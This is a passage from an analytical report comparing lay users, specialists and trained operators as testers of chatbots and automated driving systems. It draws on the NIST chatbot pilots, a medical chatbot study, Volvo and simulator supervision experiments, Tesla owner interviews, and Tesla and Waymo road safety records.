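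Seven expert annotators then read 508 of the dialogues and answered set questions about them. Red teamers and field testers filled in questionnaires about their own sessions. In *Branching Out*, Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025) converted the answers to risk scores from 0 to 10, where 10 is the worst. They published the scores for one application in each scenario, using 196 sessions and questionnaires from 19 field testers and 51 red teamers. Each column in the table covers a different application doing a different task, so scores can be compared only within a column.

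| Level of testing, and who judged | Travel | TV | Meals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing, annotators | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming, annotators | 3.52 | 3.75 | 3.74 |
| Red teaming, red teamers | 2.24 | 3.34 | 3.05 |
| Field testing, annotators | 3.06 | 3.58 | 3.56 |
| Field testing, field testers | 1.67 | 5.00 | 2.03 |

Annotators and testers agreed that the applications did more well than badly, but the annotators saw more risk in five of the six comparisons. Testers may have missed outdated information, because people often ask a chatbot when they don't know the answer and so find it hard to notice that the answer is old. In the field tests of the meal planner, annotators gave a score of 5.12 for out-of-date information, while users gave a score of 2.03 for inaccuracy. For the TV application, the scores were 4.11 and 1.67. In the travel scenario, though, users scored inaccuracy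 slightly more harshly than annotators scored out-of-date information. The annotators' harshest scores, about 7.4 in all three field tests, were for low-value information, which the field testers' questionnaire did not cover.

Field testers rated the TV application worse than the annotators did. They were lukewarm about its helpfulness, completeness and satisfaction, giving it a score of 5.00, which corresponds to the midpoint of the questionnaire's seven-point scales. But they gave it 0.0, the best possible score, on whether the chatbot had revealed spoilers, while annotators scored guardrail violations at 3.26. Both may have been right, because NIST also counts it as a violation when a chatbot withholds something it was free to share, and a user would experience that as an unhelpful, incomplete answer. Alternatively, some users may have read a spoiler without recognising it, because they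 had not seen the episode.

In the scripted travel sessions, the annotators found no out-of-date information, but they did find some when people planned their own trips. For meals, the script produced by far the worst score. Greenberg and colleagues offer several possible explanations: users may have missed faults that annotators caught, the application may handle isolated automated questions poorly, or the script may not resemble the way people plan meals.

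The pilot was too small to settle which explanation is right. The scores have no margins of error, and Greenberg and colleagues warn against using them to rank models. The annotators and testers answered different questions, which the researchers matched up only afterwards. The experts were also an imperfect standard for comparison, because they answered "unable to determine" in 111 of 741 annotations when asked whether a chatbot had violated a guardrail. NIST plans to write the two sets of questions together, and in September 2026 it published a manual for planning evaluations of this type.

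### Medical knowledge that did not reach the patient

Bean, Payne and colleagues gave lay people a task with known right answers in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They released the results in 2025, and *Nature Medicine* published them in February 2026. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on what each patient should do, using a five-step scale from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. In one scenario, a student gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

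The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups used a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The fourth, a control group, could use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Participants imagined they were the patient, named the conditions they suspected and chose what to do.

When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models identified at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as the people using the models, and its odds of identifying a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs.

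Bean and colleagues searched the conversations and found two places where the models' knowledge got lost. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, partly because users had not told them enough. In a sample of 30 transcripts, 16 users left out important details in their first message, and nine of those never mentioned further symptoms. The users had the whole scenario in front of them but did not know which parts mattered.

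Most of the remaining loss came after the model had given a relevant answer. Models suggested 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, of which 34% were correct. Participants listed 1.3 conditions, of which 39% were correct, so they were only slightly better than chance at picking the right ones from the model's suggestions. Some advice was also erratic. When two users described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

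This would have been hard to predict from the usual tests of medical models. MedQA, one such test, uses multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. Each question contains the relevant facts and a list of answers, so the model doesn't have to get the facts from a patient or convince anyone of the answer. Bean and colleagues selected 236 questions about the conditions in their scenarios. The models usually scored above the 60% pass mark, and in several cases a model scored over 80% on a topic where fewer than 20% of its users succeeded. Exam scores were largely unrelated to how well users did.

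The researchers also replaced the participants with another language model, which played the patient in 300 conversations. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, nearly twice as often as people did. They also varied far less than people. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and model, either all ten simulated patients chose the right action or none did. The scenarios that were hard for them were not reliably hard for people. A developer relying on simulation would have overestimated how well the product worked and looked for its weaknesses in the wrong scenarios.

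Participants were paid £2.25 to act out a scenario, and someone with a real headache might describe it more carefully, or panic. The scenarios covered common conditions. All three models date from 2024, and newer ones have more medical knowledge, but Bean and colleagues thought it unclear whether the improvement would reach users or merely widen the gap between how the models perform alone and how they perform with users. The study also had no group of doctors using the same chatbots. Bean and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which doctors with a language model diagnosed only marginally better than doctors without one, and worse than the model alone. So some of the loss may occur whenever a person works with a model, however much medicine that person knows.

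### Non-experts hunting for bias

Bean's participants exposed failures by accident while trying to get help. *Exposing AI Bias by Crowdsourcing* (Guo, Venkit and colleagues, 2025) reports on a university competition in which non-experts deliberately looked for failures by writing prompts to make AI tools give biased answers. The researchers identified reproducible biases in eight categories from the entries and catalogued the strategies that had worked.

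The competition shows that lay people can do targeted testing when everyday experience is enough to recognise the failure. Someone who has often met a stereotype can spot it in a chatbot's answer without training. But no group of specialists tested the same tools, so we can't tell whether the lay people found anything that specialists would have missed. As with other targeted testing, the entries also can't be used to estimate how often customers would encounter these biases.

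### Causing a failure and recognising it

A developer learns of a failure only if someone makes the product fail and someone, not necessarily the same person, recognises the failure. Expertise matters most for recognition. In Bean's experiment, a participant who decided to stay at home with a dangerous headache did not know that this was wrong, and only the doctors' answers revealed the mistake. The meal planner's users had a similar problem with out-of-date information. Extra testers can make up for a small chance of noticing a fault, as the students with jEdit did, but if a wrong answer convinces everyone who reads it, adding more testers or customers will not produce any reports.

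Lay people are most useful for causing failures that depend on what a user leaves out, misunderstands or ignores. A doctor writing a test question will tend to include the symptoms that matter, because she knows which ones do. An engineer's script has the same weakness, and so did a language model pretending to be a patient, at least in 2024. There is less evidence that the user must be a lay person, because the doctors in the earlier experiment gained little from their model.

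Either lay people or specialists can find glaring faults, such as the bank's late refusal, and a handful of people is enough. For less obvious faults, a developer can have lay people use the product and specialists examine what happened. NIST's annotators and Bean's doctors did the examining for chatbots, and with records of real conversations, specialists could do it without anyone having to recruit lay users. The work would still take specialists time. In the HP-VUE test, watching six people and writing up their 31 problems took 199 hours.

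## Experiments and interviews: how well people supervise automated driving

Someone supervising a car has only seconds to notice and correct an error, whereas a doctor can spot a chatbot's bad answer in the records months later. The harm done while a company gathers driving data therefore depends on how often its supervisors act in time. Researchers have measured this on test tracks and in simulators, where a missed failure hurts nobody, and have asked Tesla owners how they behave on real roads. Google had earlier tested how well its own staff supervised automated driving.

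### Google's employee trial

John Krafcik, who became chief executive of Google's car project in 2015, later gave more details of its commuting trial on video. According to Crider (2020), he said the company had been planning a product called Autopilot, which would drive hands-free on motorways while the driver watched. Dozens of employees took part in the trial, and the company would take the car back from anyone who did not stay alert.

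Krafcik showed reporters some of the footage in October 2017. *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel* (Dave, 2017) described drivers napping, putting on make-up and fiddling with their phones at up to 56 miles an hour. CleanTechnica (2017) reported that the company gave up on the autopilot feature a couple of days after the nap. Krafcik was describing events from before he joined the company, but his account fits what the company had written in 2015.

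He thought such drivers would find it hard to take over because they had "lost contextual awareness" (quoted in The Drive). A driver who looks up from her phone has to work out where the other cars are and what her own car is doing before she can act. In Stanford research reported by Arkansas Online (2017), most drivers who had been playing a game on a phone needed more than five seconds to regain control. At 56 miles an hour, a car travels about 125 metres in five seconds.

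The employees had more reason to stay alert than most customers, since their employer was filming them and they could lose the car. Footage of a sleeping driver doesn't show how many volunteers lapsed or how many errors they would have missed. Google kept using trained operators, so it evidently believed they would do better than commuters, but the trial did not test that.

### Watching the road and still crashing

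Google's volunteers looked away from the road. Researchers at Volvo Cars found that making drivers look at it was not enough to solve the problem. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three test-track experiments with 106 drivers, and its crash figures come from the 76 in the second and third. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) later analysed those drivers' reactions moment by moment.

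Each driver spent 30 minutes supervising a Volvo that followed another car at up to 70 kilometres an hour. A safety driver in the back seat controlled the Volvo to imitate a very reliable automated system. The researchers had told the drivers that the system had limits, for example with objects in the lane, and that they should steer or brake whenever necessary. If a driver looked away for too long or too often, she received a message to watch the road.

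After half an hour, the car in front swerved out of the lane and revealed an obstacle about three seconds ahead, either a rubbish bag or an inflatable car. An alert driver could have glimpsed it several seconds earlier from the top of a rise. The Volvo neither braked nor gave a warning.

Twenty-one of the 76 drivers (28%) hit the obstacle. The reminders kept all but one of the 76 looking at the road throughout the last two seconds. But of the 21 who crashed, none braked, about half never began to steer, and a third never touched the wheel.

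| Group | Drivers | Crashed |
|---|---|---|
| Had to keep hands on the wheel | 30 | 9 (30%) |
| Could take hands off | 46 | 12 (26%) |
| Met the inflatable car | 30 | 8 (27%) |
| Met the rubbish bag | 46 | 13 (28%) |
| High trust that the system would cope | 46 | 21 (46%) |
| Medium or low trust | 30 | 0 |

Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2021) explain in *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* that people can look straight at an object without noticing it. Victor and colleagues instead attribute the crashes to drivers not understanding that they had to act. Afterwards, 95% of those who crashed said they had expected the car to deal with the obstacle. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that this expectation delays a reaction because the obstacle grows in the driver's view as the car approaches, and someone who expects the car to brake lets it grow larger before acting. Drivers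 with high trust typically began to steer 1.1 seconds before reaching the obstacle, compared with 1.9 seconds for those with low trust.

Drivers still crashed after detailed instruction. Sixteen drivers had received written information, and the other 60 had attended a detailed classroom session. In the groups made up entirely of classroom attendees, 12 of 45 drivers crashed, almost the same share as in the whole sample.

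The drivers rated their trust after the event, which weakens the evidence linking trust to crashing. Those who hit the inflatable car may have said they trusted the system to explain why they crashed. The drivers also knew they were in a study, with no other traffic and two researchers behind them, and might have reacted sooner to a real lorry.

Cameras may be able to identify drivers who are likely to crash while supervising automation, before anything goes wrong. In *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction*, Tivesten, Victor and Gustavsson looked for warning signs in the half-hour before the obstacle appeared. The drivers who later crashed tended to look at the road ahead less, to fix their gaze on a narrow area when they did look, or to respond slowly to reminders. A rule that combined all three signs identified most of these drivers. A car with an eye tracker could apply the rule during a drive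 and switch the automation off. The rule is based on only 21 crashes, so it needs testing on other drivers.

### Failures without a warning

The Volvo drivers met one obstacle, in daylight conditions that the researchers had kept simple. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, put 48 drivers in a moving simulator and exposed each to six "silent failures", in which the car misses a hazard, gives no warning and drives on. In three, the driver could see the hazard develop, such as a parked car pulling out. In the other three, something hid the hazard at first, such as a parked vehicle with a pedestrian behind it. Half the drivers drove by day and half by night.

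The drivers did not take over in 32 of the 218 failures analysed, or about 15%. On average they took over only 1.1 seconds before the collision would have happened. They missed more failures when the hazard was hidden and at night, even though at night they trusted the system less and were more likely to tense their muscles in readiness.

This miss rate is about half of Volvo's, although the drivers faced harder scenes. They may have done better because they expected failures. They had practised on a silent failure beforehand and then met six more in a single drive, whereas the Volvo drivers had watched half an hour of faultless driving. The experiments also differed in what they counted as a success. Wang and colleagues recorded one as soon as a driver turned the wheel by more than 10 degrees or pressed the brake far enough, and then paused the simulator, so some of the successes might have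 ended in a crash.

They also tested displays projected onto the driver's view. One outlined every object the car had detected, so a pedestrian without an outline was one the car had missed. Another showed the car's planned path, and a third combined the two. The outlines raised drivers' awareness of the situation most, and more aware drivers were more likely to take over. The planned path raised drivers' trust in the system, which may not be what a supervisor needs. The drivers rated their awareness after each event, when they already knew how it had ended.

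Neither experiment shows that automation caused the misses, because people also hit things when they drive manually. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, another simulator study, found that drivers supervising the automation made their first relevant manoeuvre later, and closer to a collision, than those driving manually.

### What Tesla's beta users admitted

Between February and June 2022, a team led by Sina Nordhoff at Delft University of Technology interviewed 103 Tesla drivers by video for an average of 78 minutes each. All had Autopilot, Tesla's older and more polished system for motorways, and about four in five also had FSD Beta, the version of Full Self-Driving that Tesla was then testing with selected owners on city streets. Nordhoff, Lee and colleagues found that the same people supervised the two systems very differently (*(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot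 and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta*, 2023).

Most of the misuse the drivers admitted was with Autopilot. Forty-six people described taking their eyes off the road, 21 described driving hands-free for longer than the system allows, and 15 said their minds had wandered or they had nodded off. One had gone 44 miles without looking up. Several had hung weights on the steering wheel so the car would detect a hand; one used a tungsten bar attached with Velcro, and another used a purse of coins. One driver was talking to a companion on a familiar road when the car ran over a large block of styrofoam that neither he nor Autopilot had detected.

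FSD Beta made drivers tense. Tesla had warned them by email that it "may do the wrong thing at the worst time", and it often did. One driver counted 43 interventions on an 11-mile round trip to work. Drivers spoke of gripping the wheel, hovering a foot over the pedals and babysitting the car, and 31 said they were more ready to take over than with Autopilot. Two described driving hands-free with it. Some found supervising it too much effort and drove manually when they wanted to relax.

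Some owners felt like testers. One said he used FSD Beta "more like a job". Another had an app that picked at random from a couple of hundred addresses in his town, and he spent his evenings driving between them to find situations the car could not handle. Others repeated fixed routes after each update, or went out at half past six on a Sunday morning, when few people were about. Nine people described choosing routes for such reasons. They were doing targeted testing without training, so not all customer miles come from ordinary use.

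In *I will raise my hand and say 'I over-trust Autopilot'* (Nordhoff and Hagenzieker, 2024), the same drivers rated their trust in Autopilot and FSD Beta. None distrusted Autopilot, while 36% distrusted FSD Beta and 42% trusted it. They said their trust grew as they gained experience and as updates improved the software. A bad experience could lower it. One owner paid more attention after Autopilot hit debris on the road. A driver quoted in *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* stopped using the system for about a month after it braked from 80 to 40 miles an hour for no reason.

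Ninety per cent of participants knew that Autopilot requires hands on the wheel, and 79% knew that it does not make the car autonomous, but Nordhoff and Hagenzieker concluded that a correct understanding of the system did not prevent misuse. Camera monitoring seems to have worked better for one man. He had written an entire email while driving a Tesla without it, but said that he couldn't do that in his other Tesla, which had it.

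Many also relied on their own reactions. Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024), in *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, searched the interviews for remarks about safety and found seven in which people felt safe even though the car had not braked as they wanted. Some explained that they could quickly override it. The Volvo drivers could also have quickly overridden the car, but more than a quarter of them did not.

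The contrast between the two systems suggests that customers supervise a beta better when it performs poorly, as the theory of falling attention predicts. By mid-2025, FSD had improved so much that critical takeovers were hundreds of miles apart. Frequent mistakes had caused the alertness that people described in the interviews, and that alertness may have faded as mistakes became rarer.

Other differences could explain the contrast. Autopilot ran mostly on highways, where there is less to watch, and its drivers had used it for an average of 27 months, compared with eight for FSD Beta. One driver admitted to nodding off while using FSD on long, empty highways, so the type of road probably matters.

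### What volunteers cannot tell an interviewer

The interviewees were a different sort of customer from the 93-year-old in Tesla's advertisement. They had bought a Tesla, and the company had chosen those with FSD Beta, favouring heads of owners' clubs, people with an online following and drivers with high safety scores. They had then either answered a request in a Tesla forum or been referred by someone who had. Ninety-one per cent were men and 30% were engineers.

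The counts also do not measure how common misuse is. Forty-six people mentioned taking their eyes off the road, but others may have done it without saying so, since it is embarrassing and often illegal. People also report their own inattention poorly, because a driver whose mind has wandered may not notice what she missed. The interviews can show that customers do things such as defeating the steering-wheel sensor, and can suggest why. Researchers would need recordings from the cars to find out how often customers do these things, or whether they crash more as a result.

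### What a trained operator might add

None of these studies compared customers with trained operators, and none measured how quickly professional test drivers react to a prototype's mistakes. The nearest thing to attention data from a test programme is in *How Do Drivers Self-Regulate their Secondary Task Engagements?* (Ebel, Berger and colleagues, 2022), which used eye trackers in more than 100 cars from Mercedes-Benz's internal test fleet. Staff drive these cars both for testing and for leisure. The study analysed 10,139 occasions on which someone used the touchscreen while driving.

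When the car controlled both speed and steering, the average glance at the screen was 20% longer than in manual driving, and the odds of a glance lasting more than two seconds were 3.6 times as high. Drivers may have switched the assistance on because they wanted to use the screen, which would exaggerate the assistance's effect. Ebel and colleagues also cite a study of Tesla drivers on motorways, in which the share of glances longer than two seconds rose by 425% with Autopilot. The two results suggest that driving a company's test car doesn't protect against looking away, but they can't show which group was more careful, because the researchers counted different glances in different cars.

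Trained operators work under rules that presumably did not apply to Mercedes staff on a leisure drive, and the experiments suggest which rules should help. Everyone who crashed on Volvo's track reported high trust. If that trust led to the crashes, AVSC's advice to screen out overconfident recruits makes sense. But the interviews suggest that trust grows with experience, so a sceptical recruit may not stay sceptical after a year in a car that rarely errs.

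How well training works probably depends on what it covers. Volvo told drivers about the system's limits in a classroom session, but many still expected the car to avoid the obstacle. Practice at catching real or staged failures may work better, although Wang and colleagues gave it to all their drivers, so they couldn't measure its effect. An operator also learns before each trip where the current software is weak. Tesla's customers get release notes instead, and one owner told Nordhoff and Hagenzieker that reading the long list of improvements made him feel safer. A list of weaknesses seems more likely than a list of improvements to keep a supervisor ready to act.

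AVSC's 15-minute break every two hours should reduce fatigue, but the Volvo drivers crashed after only half an hour. Nordhoff and colleagues cite older research suggesting that people struggle to monitor automation for longer than about 30 minutes. Shorter turns at the wheel would be expensive and would not help an operator who was wide awake and expected the car to brake.

Some test programmes put a second person in the car to watch the software's display and take notes, so the driver can keep her eyes on the road. The second person could also warn the driver when a pedestrian ahead does not appear on the display. Wang and colleagues' results with outlined objects suggest that this information is useful, though a spoken warning would take up some of the few seconds the driver has to react. The Mercedes study cannot show whether having a passenger helps, because the researchers excluded every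 drive with one. A single paid operator does not guarantee safety, since the Uber test car in the fatal 2018 crash had one.

Trained operators probably look away less than customers, because an employer can ban phones, review the cabin video and dismiss people. There is much less reason to assume that they react sooner to an obstacle they are already looking at. That depends on whether they expect the car to fail, and months of uneventful driving would lead operators and customers alike to expect that it won't. These studies therefore can't supply the two catch rates needed to compare the groups' harm per recorded failure. Repeating Volvo's test with experienced operators and Tesla owners, using the same obstacle after the same half-hour of faultless driving, would give a first measurement of the difference.

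## Road records from customer fleets and test fleets

Tesla has published driving records from customers and trained drivers side by side because it wants European regulators to approve Full Self-Driving (FSD). The records appear in *Article 39*, an online dashboard named after an EU provision that lets regulators exempt new technology from existing rules. Tesla was not selling FSD in Europe when it gathered this evidence, so its European records come from its own trained drivers and its customer records come from North America.

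RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, has since approved FSD, and seven other countries have granted national approvals, according to The News International's *Tesla FSD Europe approval faces safety doubts* (2026). EU-wide approval needs votes from 55% of member states, representing 65% of the population. The vote may take place on 15 December 2026, according to the *Q&A* (2026) by ETSC, a European road safety group, and Tesla now calls the product Tesla Assisted Driving. Outsiders can check only part of Tesla's case because the company asked to keep its safety file sealed, according to Popa's *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (2026).

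### No collisions in a million miles

From January to October 2025, North American customers drove about 1.91 billion miles with FSD on Tesla's newest hardware and had 382 major collisions, meaning crashes in which an airbag or similar restraint deployed. Trained drivers covered 993,940 miles with FSD in Europe, and Tesla reports no major or minor collisions "due to FSD performance". That wording may exclude crashes that Tesla blamed on someone else, whereas the customer figure includes all major collisions regardless of who caused them.

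By the rule of three, zero major collisions over that distance is compatible with a rate of up to about 3 per million miles, which is 15 times the rate in the customer fleet. Tesla gives the distance as 793,000 miles elsewhere on the dashboard, which would raise the limit to 3.8.

The table compares the two FSD fleets with Tesla owners driving manually in cars with active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking. The last column gives the chance that each group would have no major collisions in 993,940 miles at its usual rate.

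| Group | Miles (millions) | Major collisions | Per million miles | Chance of none in 993,940 miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained drivers with FSD, Europe | 0.99 | 0 | 0 to about 3 | |
| Customers with FSD, North America | 1,912 | 382 | 0.20 | 82% |
| Owners driving manually, Europe | 7,826 | 2,229 | 0.28 | 75% |
| Owners driving manually, North America | 24,990 | 12,668 | 0.51 | 60% |

European owners driving without FSD would therefore cover the trained drivers' distance without a major collision three times in four. To show with 95% confidence that FSD has fewer major collisions per mile than these owners, the trained drivers would have to cover about 10.5 million miles without one. Minor collisions are more common, so their absence is slightly better evidence. Tesla counts a collision as minor if no airbag deploys but the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds.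 European owners had about 1.2 major or minor collisions per million miles, and would have none over the trained fleet's distance nearly one time in three.

Seven traffic safety researchers told Reuters that the trained fleet's mileage was too small to compare crash rates, The News International reported. Tesla therefore also compared events far more frequent than crashes, such as hard braking and horn use. Some of the researchers thought these were poor indicators of danger. The horn is an especially odd choice because only the person at the wheel can sound it, not FSD. Tesla trains its European test drivers "to use the system with as little human input as possible", so they would presumably honk less than owners do, however well the software drove.

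### Failures on fixed routes

The trained drivers produced much more useful evidence on six fixed routes in Amsterdam, Barcelona, Copenhagen, Munich, Paris and Rome. Tesla chose roads with many roundabouts, tram lines, cyclists and awkward junctions, and had not trained the software on these routes. Between June and November 2025, the drivers completed 611 runs and scored how FSD handled about 233,000 encounters with things like traffic lights and pedestrian crossings.

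| Encounter | Tests | Failures | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus lane to avoid | 1,329 | 95 | 92.9% |
| Stop sign | 2,707 | 191 | 92.9% |
| Motorway exit | 861 | 51 | 94.1% |
| Traffic light | 34,024 | 846 | 97.5% |
| Roundabout | 6,974 | 74 | 98.9% |
| Pedestrian crossing | 47,474 | 161 | 99.7% |
| All 24 types | 233,021 | 2,267 | 99.0% |

Based on the route lengths and the number of runs, the cars drove about 14,200 miles and failed an encounter roughly every six miles. One takeover at a junction with a traffic light and a crossing may have counted as more than one failure. Tesla's engineers had no collisions to study from a million miles of crash records, but they had more than 2,000 failures, sorted by type, from about 1.4% of that distance.

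Repeating a route also helps locate a fault. In one city, the cars took a motorway exit correctly in only 87 of 113 daytime tests, apparently at the same exit each time. In the other five cities, they made every daytime exit. An engineer can return to that exit with a new version of the software and see whether the fault remains.

The tests have the disadvantage of covering few places. Judging by the daytime counts for each city, all 2,707 stop-sign tests took place at about two dozen signs. The 7% failure rate applies only to those signs, and Tesla says it did not intend the routes to represent ordinary driving.

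Tesla also decided what counted as a pass. An encounter passed unless the test driver judged that she had to take over to stay safe or prevent a traffic violation. So if a car rolled slowly through a stop sign and the driver let it, Tesla could count the encounter as a pass. Tesla reports that none of the failures was "safety-critical", which is another judgement by its own staff. Nobody can tell from these scores how many of the 2,267 failures would have ended in a crash if the driver had not taken over.

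The number of failures counted in road records depends on how a failure is defined. Tesla took 708 random recordings in which a car from its European test fleet exceeded the speed limit it had detected. In 98% of the cases Tesla analysed, the car was going no faster than the median speed of the traffic around it. Tesla uses these recordings to argue for an exemption that would let FSD exceed the detected limit to keep up with other cars, but a road safety group might have counted all 708 as failures.

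### Emergency braking on local streets

Tesla's cars brake automatically when they detect an imminent collision, whether a person or the software is driving, so the two groups can also be compared by their rates of emergency braking. In North America, the cars of customers using FSD braked this way 56 times per million miles on local streets, 84% less often than cars driven manually by their owners. In Europe, the trained drivers' cars did so 683 times per million miles on local streets, slightly more often than cars driven manually by their owners (654).

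The trained drivers had 37 emergency braking events over the 54,000 miles they drove on local streets in Europe. They would have had about six if FSD had reduced these events as much there as it did in North America. Tesla points out that the number is small and that the cars changed software versions during the period. The events were also clustered, with daily counts that varied about six times as much as they would if the events had been independent. A few difficult streets or test sessions may have caused many of them.

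The drivers' instructions could also explain part of the gap. A customer who sees her car heading for a parked van will probably brake before the emergency system does, so the near miss will not be counted. A test driver who has learned to leave the software alone waits longer, so more of the software's errors lead to emergency braking. Tesla similarly says that these records show FSD's "true performance" in Europe because of the lack of driver input. If so, its customers' low rate of emergency braking partly reflects their own driving. On motorways and main roads, though, the trained drivers' cars had only five emergency braking events in about 680,000 miles, so their instructions cannot have made much difference there.

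### What the customer rate measures

Records from the customer fleet, unlike those from the trained fleet, can show how often serious crashes happen and whether the rate is changing. On busy town streets, customers using FSD had 0.67 major collisions per million miles in 2024 and 0.38 in 2025. The fall is too large to put down to chance, and owners driving manually did not improve nearly as much. RDW and Tesla spent several months auditing these records, checking for duplicates and whether FSD had been on at the time. Tesla counts a crash against FSD if the software was active at any point in the five seconds before impact, so the crash still counts if the driver takes over just before it.

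Comparing this rate with manual driving is harder. Tesla acknowledges that it did not control for weather, traffic, time of day or the difficulty of the situation, and that these may affect where owners choose to switch FSD on. If owners drive manually in snow or through roadworks, their most dangerous miles count as manual, which makes FSD look safer even if it never prevents a crash. Tesla describes its results as associations rather than causal estimates.

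Tesla did record the type of road. Customers drove 63% of their FSD miles on motorways, where major collisions are rarest, whereas European owners drove only 45% of their manual miles there. Across all roads, the customers' major collision rate is 30% lower than the European owners' rate. Reweighting the customers' miles to match the European mix of roads raises their rate from 0.20 to 0.24 per million miles and shrinks the difference to 14%. On motorways, the two rates are almost identical. The comparison may be unfair to FSD, because North American roads seem to be more dangerous. Tesla owners who drive manually there have nearly twice as many major collisions per mile as those in Europe.

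Drivers and cars differ too. In a separate study of lane changes, Tesla compared FSD with manual driving only in cars that had the newest hardware and whose owners had enabled FSD. On motorways, it counted 8 minor collisions in 163 million lane changes with FSD, and 528 in 106 million without it. Comparing similar owners and cars removes one source of bias, but the drivers still decided which lane changes to make manually. For example, a driver who needs to squeeze into a short gap before an exit may change lanes manually instead of waiting for FSD.

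Tesla's definition of a collision may also exclude some of the worst crashes. If a two-tonne car travelling at 50 km/h hits a 75-kilogram pedestrian, the impact slows the car by less than 2 km/h. Unless the crash sets off an airbag or similar device, Tesla would count it as neither a major nor a minor collision.

The figure of 0.20 describes the car and its driver together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one version of FSD makes a dangerous error every 50,000 miles and customers catch 99% of them, while another errs every 500,000 miles and customers catch 90%. Both would crash once every 5 million miles, the rate Tesla reports, so a regulator could not tell from the crash rate which version Tesla has. Without a supervisor, the first version would crash 100 times as often and the second ten times as often.

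Records of customers' takeovers would help to separate the two, but the dashboard does not include them. Tesla says that customers are taking over less often, but the study it cites, its own study of fatigue, has no figures on takeovers. Even if takeovers have become less frequent, the reason could be that the software has improved or that drivers have stopped noticing its errors.

Tesla offers evidence that customers pay attention. Its cars warned drivers about inattention in the seven seconds before only 2.5% of 513 million lane changes with FSD in North America. This figure includes only the lapses the cars detected. Popa reported in September 2026 that a US congressman had asked regulators whether Tesla's driver monitoring works, after footage emerged of 43 Tesla drivers asleep at the wheel.

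The customer record may have worsened since the period Tesla's dashboard covers. Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a newsletter article critical of Tesla, argues that crashes with FSD have risen faster than miles driven. Part of any such rise would come from a change in where people use FSD. According to the newsletter, roads other than motorways made up 42% of FSD miles in October 2026, up from 36% a year earlier. At the rates on Tesla's dashboard, this change would raise the overall rate of major collisions by about 7% even if FSD had not become worse on any type of road.

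### Simulating what the car would have done

Waymo tried to separate its software's performance from that of its trained operators by working out what would have happened if the operators had not taken over. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) covers 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove around Phoenix in 2019 with operators at the wheel, and 65,000 driverless miles from 2019 and 2020.

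For each takeover, the team began with the car's position, speed and sensor recordings at the moment the operator intervened. They ran the same version of the software from that point to simulate where the car would have gone over the next few seconds. They compared this simulated path with the recorded paths of everyone else on the road. If the paths did not overlap, there was no collision in the simulation.

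An overlap did not necessarily mean a crash, because other people might have acted differently if the operator had not taken over. In an example from Schwall and colleagues, the car slows for a pedestrian who is not going to cross, but the operator takes over and keeps going, so the driver behind has no reason to brake. In the simulation, the Waymo car slows down and the recorded path of the car behind goes straight through it, but a real driver would have braked. In such cases, the team replaced the recorded path with a model of how people brake and swerve to avoid collisions, including their reaction time. If the vehicles still touched, the team estimated how badly the people involved might have been hurt.

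More than 99.9% of takeovers led to no contact in the simulation. Since there were 29 simulated contacts, there must have been more than 29,000 takeovers, or at least one every 210 miles or so. Many would have been routine, because Waymo included every switch to manual driving. Treating each takeover as an avoided collision would have exaggerated the number of collisions avoided about a thousandfold.

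Waymo's cars made contact with something 20 times, and operators avoided another 27 contacts by intervening. In two of the 20, simulation showed that the contact would have been worse without the operator. The paper classes those two as simulated, so its totals are 18 actual and 29 simulated contacts. Excluding the one contact that involved a driverless car, trained operators avoided 27 of 46 contacts, or 59%.

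That is the closest thing in these records to a measured catch rate, but it understates the operators' skill. In most of the actual contacts, another car hit a Waymo vehicle from behind, often while the Waymo was stopped, and an operator can do little to prevent that. None of the 47 contacts would have been expected to cause severe injuries. The worst was a simulated crash in which an oncoming driver turned left across the Waymo car's path.

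The simulations depend on Waymo's own software and its model of how people react. The model gave one fixed response to each situation, but real drivers vary, and one looking at her phone might not have braked at all. Schwall and colleagues accept that some of the simulated crashes would not have happened and that some takeovers they judged harmless may have prevented a crash. They also say that 6.1 million miles is too few to measure the rate of severe crashes. Still, the method produces an estimate of how the software would drive alone, which neither Tesla's customer crash rate nor its trained drivers' pass rate can provide. Waymo's engineers also added each takeover to a library of scenarios for testing later versions.

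### Robotaxis with and without monitors

In June 2025, Tesla began offering robotaxi rides in Austin in about a dozen Model Ys with a human observer in the front seat (Techdirt, *Trump NHTSA 'Investigates' Tesla Robotaxis*, 2025). By mid-January 2026, the fleet had 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles, or one every 57,000 miles, according to *By Tesla's own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse* (Gioino, 2026). The "4x" comes from comparing this rate with Tesla's estimate that an average driver has a minor collision every 229,000 miles.

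The comparison is weaker than it sounds. In two of the five most recent crashes, a robotaxi backed into an object at 1 or 2 miles an hour. These bumps were too slow to change the car's speed by 8 km/h (5 miles an hour), so they would not count as collisions under the definition on Tesla's European dashboard. In another crash, the robotaxi was stationary when it and a bus collided. In the most worrying of the five, a robotaxi drove straight into a fixed object at 17 miles an hour.

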